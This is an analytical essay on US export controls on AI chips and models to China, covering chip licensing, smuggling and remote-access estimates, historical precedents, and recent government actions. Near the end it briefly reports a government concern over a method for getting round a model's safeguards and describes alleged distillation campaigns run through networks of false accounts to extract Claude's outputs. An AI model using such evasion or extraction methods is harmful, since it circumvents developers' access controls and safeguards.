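American policy has swung between the two arguments since early 2025. When the Trump administration restricted the H20 that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume. American officials then said they expected the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue, but by late August they had published no regulation requiring this. By then Chinese regulators had begun to oppose the chip, according to iDNES.cz's *Nvidia výrazně navýšila tržby i zisk, investoři mají přesto obavy*. By November Nvidia had earned about $50 million from H20 sales under the new licences, as Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025 November 2025* (2025) records. This was less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue for a single quarter.

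On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It promises case-by-case review, not approval, and sets conditions of four kinds:

- Performance. A chip must score below 21,000 on a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000. The chip's memory must also transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.
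- Quantity. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- Testing. An independent American laboratory must check the chips in the United States before export, though it may test a sample from each batch.
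- Users. The chips may not go to military users. The buyer must screen anyone who will use them remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.

The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* cites an estimate that the H200 performs about twice as well as the H20. On the measure in the BIS rule, the H200 scores more than six times as high. The gap depends on the task because the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's, but the H20 does far less arithmetic.

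The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from anywhere else. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so those chips have to enter the United States before going to China, and Washington collects its fee through a tariff when they enter. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on chips in two narrow performance ranges, which match the H200 and a competing AMD chip. Chips for American data centres, research, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt, according to Mondaq (2026), so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose an import tariff.

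Far fewer chips reached China than the policy allowed. BIS had approved more than 879,000 of this class by May 2026. But in the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200.

Much of the delay was on the Chinese side. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. About 600,000 H200 chips were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It is unclear how many of these chips Nvidia had already counted as sales. On 17 November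 the company said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason. CoCom seldom had to consider whether its target would accept an approved sale, because Soviet agencies wanted far more Western equipment than they could get.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Many members of Congress do not want such decisions left to the president alone. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act, which borrows its procedure from the review of major foreign arms sales (Newsmax, *GOP Rift* (2026)). Under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports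 to China* (2026)).

This power would probably be weaker than it looks. The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, although the threat of a vote has sometimes led a president to change or delay one. The notice period might have a similar effect on chip sales.

The version that congressional leaders have cleared for this year's defence bill goes further and bans the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland also describes provisions against remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The White House added these provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), but had not endorsed the act as of early November.

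In January, David Sacks and the activist Laura Loomer, among others, objected that the bill would take control of chip policy away from Trump. Mast replied that this was Nvidia's lobbying line.

The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would change little at first, because Trump has already said that China should not get them. It would mainly stop him from offering them in trade talks, as he did with the H20. If the ban became law this month and lapsed after 18 months, it would end in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips would be at least one generation behind Nvidia's best. CoCom also used such delays, but its members decided together when an older product could be exported. Under the Act, Congress and the president would decide, and allied governments would have no vote.

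## How far China can be kept from advanced chips

A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China will hold Chinese companies back only if they cannot get the same computing power in other ways. They can buy whatever older chips Washington permits, buy smuggled chips, use Chinese ones or rent chips in other countries. Chinese AI developers also use the technology they obtain skillfully, whereas Soviet factories often wasted it. The effect of the controls therefore depends mainly on how much computing power Chinese developers can still get.

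### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will probably ship about 1.5 million of them in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese account of a Wall Street Journal story that relied on unnamed insiders. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Both 2026 figures are plans, and a factory problem could still disrupt them.

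Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best, according to UDN. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's chips without EUV machines and gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with comparable technology. Software is another weakness. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

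That judgement may be going out of date. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4, a large open-weight model that its engineers had tuned for Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind American ones and that the only remaining problem is that Chinese factories can't make enough of them. He expects production capacity to be the main constraint through 2028, and expects that constraint to ease considerably in about five years.

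High-bandwidth memory may be even scarcer than processors. In late November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making it in volume. Huawei ships high-bandwidth memory under its own name but has not disclosed who makes it. The supply will run out if it comes from old stocks of foreign parts, but if a Chinese factory has learned to make the memory, Huawei has escaped one of the most important American controls.

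Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's share could shrink even while its output grows, because the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a company that doubles its output each year loses a fifth of its share annually.

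Chinese chipmakers plan to increase their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, UDN reports. That would require a great many machines, and analysts think China must eventually build its own EUV machines to stop depending on foreign technology. They expect China to take at least ten years to match the existing machines, and the most pessimistic say 50.

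### China's share of the world's computing power

Researchers compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this unit to add up all the chips Chinese companies could use, including those abroad, around the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range | Method |
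|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Estimates of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | Simulation based on press reports and known cases |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Reported shipments multiplied by each chip's stated performance |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |
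| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the four |

As a check, Corvino estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* how much computing power Chinese companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. He and Zakaria compared results only after finishing. Corvino admits that his method involved more guesswork and that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

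The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it is 1.8 million, or 9 per cent. Epoch AI used customs records and data on Chinese production to reach a similar estimate: about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. On these figures, China has about 14 per cent as much computing power as the United States, which matches the research firm Bernstein's estimate for 2025.

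The agreement offers limited reassurance, because Zakaria took many of his sales figures from Epoch AI. Public data on Chinese data centres are also poor. The Federal Reserve (2026), which counted verified computing systems, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds. Measuring in H100 equivalents can also mislead. Nvidia's H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, but its fast memory arguably makes it the better chip for running trained models.

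Even so, China has far less computing power than the United States. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, nearly as many as Zakaria's estimate for all the chips inside China. American computing power is also more concentrated, which helps a developer train one very large model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

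Chinese models trail by much less than one might expect from these numbers. The best are some months behind the best publicly available American models, though American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the leading American model only 2.7 percentage points ahead of the leading Chinese one, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles such figures. The index drew on the Arena leaderboard, where people choose the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Such votes may not reflect differences in long or difficult tasks. Chinese developers can narrow the gap without more chips, for example by training their models on the outputs of American ones.

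### How much smuggling adds

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used indictments and press investigations to compile cases of chips diverted up to the end of 2025. In these cases, smugglers allegedly diverted a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversions. American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The prosecutors specifically identify $510 million worth as having reached China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed appeared to have tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations on the list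 remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Other smuggling has presumably gone undetected. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It scaled up the known cases, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, and got about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI computing power in China would be smuggled.

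The assumption about detection matters a great deal, and Epoch AI based it partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but Epoch AI's second method borrows from that work, so the two estimates are not independent. Trade statistics provide a separate clue, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

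Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls but does not defeat them. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power but only 3 per cent of the world's. Buyers also pay as much as twice the manufacturer's price and cannot count on Nvidia to repair a large installation.

Even a leak that barely adds to China's total supply of chips can matter to its military. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost only $1.7 million, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. CoCom had the same difficulty, because a single computer or set of plans could help a weapons designer. Controls on AI chips are much better suited to limiting how many large models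 China can train and run than to keeping a few servers from a particular military laboratory.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies may get more computing power from rented chips than from any other source. CoCom faced nothing on this scale. Engineers could use distant computers over telephone lines by the 1970s, but no Western company could have rented the Soviet Union computing power equal to a third of the country's total.

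In 2023, BIS barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were. In May 2026 it confirmed that this still applied to their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Renting was treated differently, because BIS had advised that a company providing computing power does not export anything to its customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres there offered Chinese customers the use of these chips.

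Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute they rent to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, by subtracting what American AI developers rent from the roughly 16 million that American cloud companies own. Zakaria's estimate of about one million is near the bottom of that range.

The time signals take to travel between China and a distant data centre probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from training large models on these chips. Zakaria doubts that they can because of this delay, but a reader of his article disputed this with a stronger argument. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but they can all be in the same Malaysian building, and the engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and collect the results. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad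 are probably a greater obstacle.

### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. It covers the combined performance of all the chips these companies can use, whether at one site or across several that work as one.

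The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the same measure here as in its rule on the H200: a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The official definition counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. According to the official text reproduced in Gomsa (2026), the highest score counts if a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, and the speed must be the one for "dense" data. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" data, where a chip can skip some of the zeros.

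For the H100, the calculation is as follows:

1. The advertised speed is 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparse data, and half that with dense data, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*. The relevant speed is therefore 1,979 trillion. This figure already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so there is no need to double it again.
2. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a score of 15,832. The 16-bit speed is half as high, so it gives the same score.
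3. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96. A data centre could give Chinese customers access to 757 H100 chips without passing the threshold, but not 758.

Using the advertised speed by mistake would give 379 chips. The H200 has the same score as the H100, while about 334 of the newer B200 chips would together pass the threshold.

This limit is low. The AI Diffusion Framework would have let each customer receive more than twice as much a year without a licence, and OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was over 2,000 times the limit. A Chinese company could run a modest service abroad within the limit, but a developer would need a licence or a way round the rule to train a leading model.

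### What data centres and their suppliers must do

Most of the new duties fall on private companies, which have to find out who is using the chips:

- Suppliers must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.
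- Data centres need permission if they later start giving Chinese companies access above the threshold, even if they bought the chips for someone else. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can thus become subject to a new requirement.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Counted from 19 November, that gives them until 17 February 2027.
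- Both have to look beyond the direct customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight add that a separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates and exempts approved companies. BIS has threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip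 imports and electricity use.

The rule has several gaps. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country, so it would not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips there. Data centres that provide computing power only for recommending products or content are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement. BIS will also consider licence applications case by case, without the presumption of refusal that applies to most direct sales to China.

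The rule may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it clearer powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies, and encourages companies that broke that rule to come forward.

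BIS can threaten a foreign data centre because the data centre will want more American chips. That threat should work well while Nvidia's chips are scarce and Huawei has few to sell abroad. It would weaken if data centres in Malaysia could buy Chinese chips of similar quality.

### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the defence bill, targets smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported advanced chips have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

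One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply.

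A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one does not prove that it is in China, because a busy network also causes delays. Officials would have to investigate chips that kept failing the test or stopped replying, but they would at least know where to start. CoCom often lost track of equipment after delivery, and BIS has too few inspectors to visit every data centre that buys Nvidia chips.

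Location checks would do nothing about the chips already in China unless Nvidia could add the feature remotely and the chips' owners let it. The checks would not reveal remote access either. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses all day would pass every check, so the United States would still need the BIS rule or a similar one.

### Whether controls have slowed China or helped its chipmakers

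One view is that a shortage of chips has slowed China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei and other Chinese companies cannot meet demand even at home because controls on chipmaking equipment keep them from producing AI chips at scale. Liang's complaint about factory capacity supports this, and he has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR also reportedly rose by about 20 per cent as demand exceeded supply. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The chip shortage may explain part of that gap because it limits how many customers a company can serve, though many other things affect revenue.

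The opposing view is that controls have pushed Chinese companies to innovate and given them a protected market. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the AI chips supplied to Chinese cloud companies fell from more than half to zero in 18 months. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate the market for AI servers (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). DeepSeek gave Huawei's engineers early access to its V4 model but did not offer it to Nvidia. UDN reports that the Chinese government is encouraging chipmakers to license their alternative production methods to one another.

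Both views can be right, because they concern different controls. Controls on chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, which gives it income and feedback from users. Controls on equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for them. If Washington had restricted only chips, Huawei would have gained a large market and been free to build the factories to supply it. The argument that controls help Chinese chipmakers is therefore much stronger against restrictions on Nvidia's chips than against restrictions on ASML's equipment.

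Chinese companies buy Chinese chips because of their own government's policies as well as American controls. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, long before the present controls. According to UDN, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said that letting China buy Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Ding and other officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. If Beijing reserves the market for Huawei anyway, as the Institute for Progress expects, selling China more chips would do little to hold Huawei back.

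Some of the innovation that critics credit to the controls consists of ways to cope with them. Chinese engineers have become good at multi-patterning, at stacking circuits and at linking many weak chips to do the work of fewer strong ones. These skills are valuable, but companies with EUV machines and better chips can achieve the same results more cheaply. DeepSeek's work on making models more efficient, by contrast, would be useful to any developer, but American companies can adopt the published methods and run them on far more chips.

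### What China would have done without controls

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to estimate how much computing power China would have had without the controls. This includes how many foreign chips Chinese companies would have bought, how many Chinese chips they would have bought instead of foreign ones, and how much better the Chinese chips would have been if SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines. Comparing China with the United States does not provide this estimate, because China might have trailed anyway. Comparing Huawei's sales before and after 2022 does not provide it either, because sales would probably have grown with the demand for AI.

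Zakaria's figures allow a rough illustration for the chips alone. In the year before October 2023, when Nvidia could still sell China slightly slower versions of its best chips, Chinese customers bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents. If their purchases had then grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world market, they would have bought about 1.35 million in 2024 and 2025 together. They actually got about 245,000 legally and, by the central estimates of Zakaria and Epoch AI, another 450,000 to 660,000 from smugglers. On these assumptions, the controls had kept between 450,000 and 650,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips from Chinese customers by the end of 2025.

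By then, Chinese companies had made about 900,000 H100-equivalents of their own. If half to three-quarters of these were made only because of the controls, the controls made no difference to the total inside China. If Huawei and its rivals would have made most of them anyway, the controls reduced the total by up to a quarter. The effect could lie outside this range, because Chinese customers may have bought extra chips in 2023 to prepare for tighter rules, and their later purchases might have grown faster or slower than the world market.

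The harm to China should also be growing. In the same projection, Chinese companies buy about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 alone, far more than they bought in the previous two years. To replace those chips, Chinese factories would have to increase their output as fast as Nvidia's suppliers do, without EUV machines and with little high-bandwidth memory of their own.

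## Models that can be copied, published and imitated

A Chinese company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model may still be able to imitate one or get a copy, since a model is just a file.

### How a model differs from a milling machine

Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines. To get a fifth, Soviet shipyards had to find another seller or learn to build one.

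A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer it in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The same link could transfer it in about 37 minutes at one byte per weight. The sender keeps the original, and the recipient can make more copies at almost no cost.

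In this respect, a model is closer to the know-how that the Bucy Report warned about than to a machine. But know-how takes years to learn, while a model works as soon as its new owner loads it onto enough chips.

Models spread in three main ways, and an export control can do something different about each:

- Publication. A developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. A government can forbid its own developers to do this, but it can't call back what they have already published, and it has no say over developers in other countries.
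- Theft. An employee or an intruder copies weights that the developer meant to keep private. This is already a crime, so an export ban adds little except a further penalty. A government can do more by making developers guard the file.
- Distillation. A customer puts many questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights does not apply. A government can restrict who may use the model, or punish companies that abuse their access.

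Weights can also leak through people who received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

### CoCom's exemption for software

CoCom's members dealt with easily copied goods late in the committee's life. In 1991, when they replaced their industrial list with a shorter one, they adopted a General Software Note that freed much software from control. The note exempted programs that shops sold from stock to any customer and that buyers could install without much help from the supplier. It also exempted software "in the public domain", meaning that anyone could pass it on without restriction. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement later kept the note in their own lists.

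The reasoning was much the same as for personal computers, except that a Soviet official who bought one program in a Vienna shop could copy it for a whole ministry.

The note is CoCom's closest precedent for a rule on open-weight models. A model that anyone may download and pass on would fit the public-domain exemption fairly well, although some developers attach licences that limit its use. But CoCom's members gave up little by freeing word processors and spreadsheets, because the specialised programs that weapons designers wanted were seldom sold in shops and stayed under control. An AI developer, by contrast, may publish its best model.

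### The disputes over encryption code

The United States did not extend the exemption to encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American law treated this software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department even if the program was already public.

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because the government did not control the export of printed books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

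Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same distinction in 1994. He asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption code printed in the back. The department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. He then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department classified it as a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, challenged the rules as a restriction on speech. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in May 1999, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government changed the rules to let anyone export publicly available encryption code after sending the authorities a copy or its web address.

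Export controls on encryption affected companies more than published code. For much of the 1990s, American firms could freely export encryption only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by searching among its roughly 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape and other firms still sold weaker versions of their products abroad, because they had assets and reputations to lose if they broke the rules. The limit probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but 40-bit keys became easier to break as computers improved.

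For AI policy, the encryption disputes are a better precedent than CoCom's machine tools, though an imperfect one. PGP ran on a home computer, while a large model needs a server full of AI chips. The legal argument may not apply to model weights either. Bernstein's lawyers could argue that programmers read code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a trillion weights, so a court might treat them as a product instead of speech. American courts have not settled the question, and a law against publishing weights would probably force them to.

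### The American control on model weights

BIS adopted its first control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Framework, announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The control applied to models with private weights that had been trained using more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Reaching that number in about a month would take some 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips if they ran at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

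A company needed a licence to send the weights of a model above the threshold to any country, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to LexBlog. A version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. But under a broad exception, companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could send weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. BIS also set strict security conditions for storing the weights of the most advanced American models abroad, which may have been the rule's most useful protection against theft.

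The control did not apply to published weights, because American export rules do not cover published software and technology. According to National Law Review, BIS also excluded any model that took less computing to train than the most advanced published one. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or the number used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was larger.

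Suppose an American company had trained a private model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest open-weight model had been trained with 5 × 10²⁵, the company would need a licence or an exception to send its model's weights abroad. If another developer then published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, the threshold would rise to that level and the private model would no longer be controlled. National Law Review's description doesn't limit this to models published by American developers, so a Chinese developer could apparently have loosened an American export control by publishing a model's weights.

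Companies could also train a published model much further without losing the exemption. The limit on extra training was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

BIS had a sensible reason for the floating threshold: there is little point in withholding a model when anyone can download a better one. Robert Mosbacher made a similar argument when he lifted export controls on office computers in 1989. But those computers became widely available over years, through the decisions of many manufacturers, whereas one developer can raise the threshold for models in an afternoon by publishing a new one. The rule was also based on the computing used in training rather than the resulting ability, so a developer that reached the same ability with less computing, for example by distillation, could stay below the threshold.

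The control on weights was never tested in practice. According to the GAO, the congressional audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Days before that deadline, the administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS left the text in its regulations until November 2026, when its rule on remote access removed both the control and the accompanying foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight.

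### The order to withdraw two models

The US government had meanwhile used export law against models more forcefully than the framework would have. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

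The government was apparently worried about a way to get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of export control law directly against AI models.

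As long as a developer keeps a model's weights and sells only access, the developer's government can withdraw the model worldwide within hours, whereas no CoCom member could have switched off a milling machine in Leningrad. Such a model is easier to control than anything on CoCom's lists, but it becomes harder to control than anything on them once the developer publishes the weights.

The order, however, treated British and Japanese customers like Chinese ones, and the Commerce Department needed no ally's agreement to issue it. Critics also argued that it gave Chinese developers of open-weight models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Less than three weeks is little time to catch up, but a foreign company that had built its product on Fable would have had good reason to look for a model nobody could switch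 off.

### What the laboratories have alleged about distillation

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A developer writes questions that call for a particular skill, collects a stronger model's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model on the rest. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work and use the grades in training.

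In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude without permission. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that controlled large networks of false accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts:

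- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers, to grade work, and to produce acceptable replies to questions on topics that China censors.
- Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million, mostly on coding, data analysis and using software tools.
- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

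According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a later, larger case. In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If all the accounts were active for the whole 45 days, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy programmer might make as many, which helps explain why such accounts are hard to spot individually. Anthropic says it looks for repetition across accounts instead.

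In July, White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used Fable to help develop Kimi K3, had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, and had used similar ones in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, as Hamit reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026).

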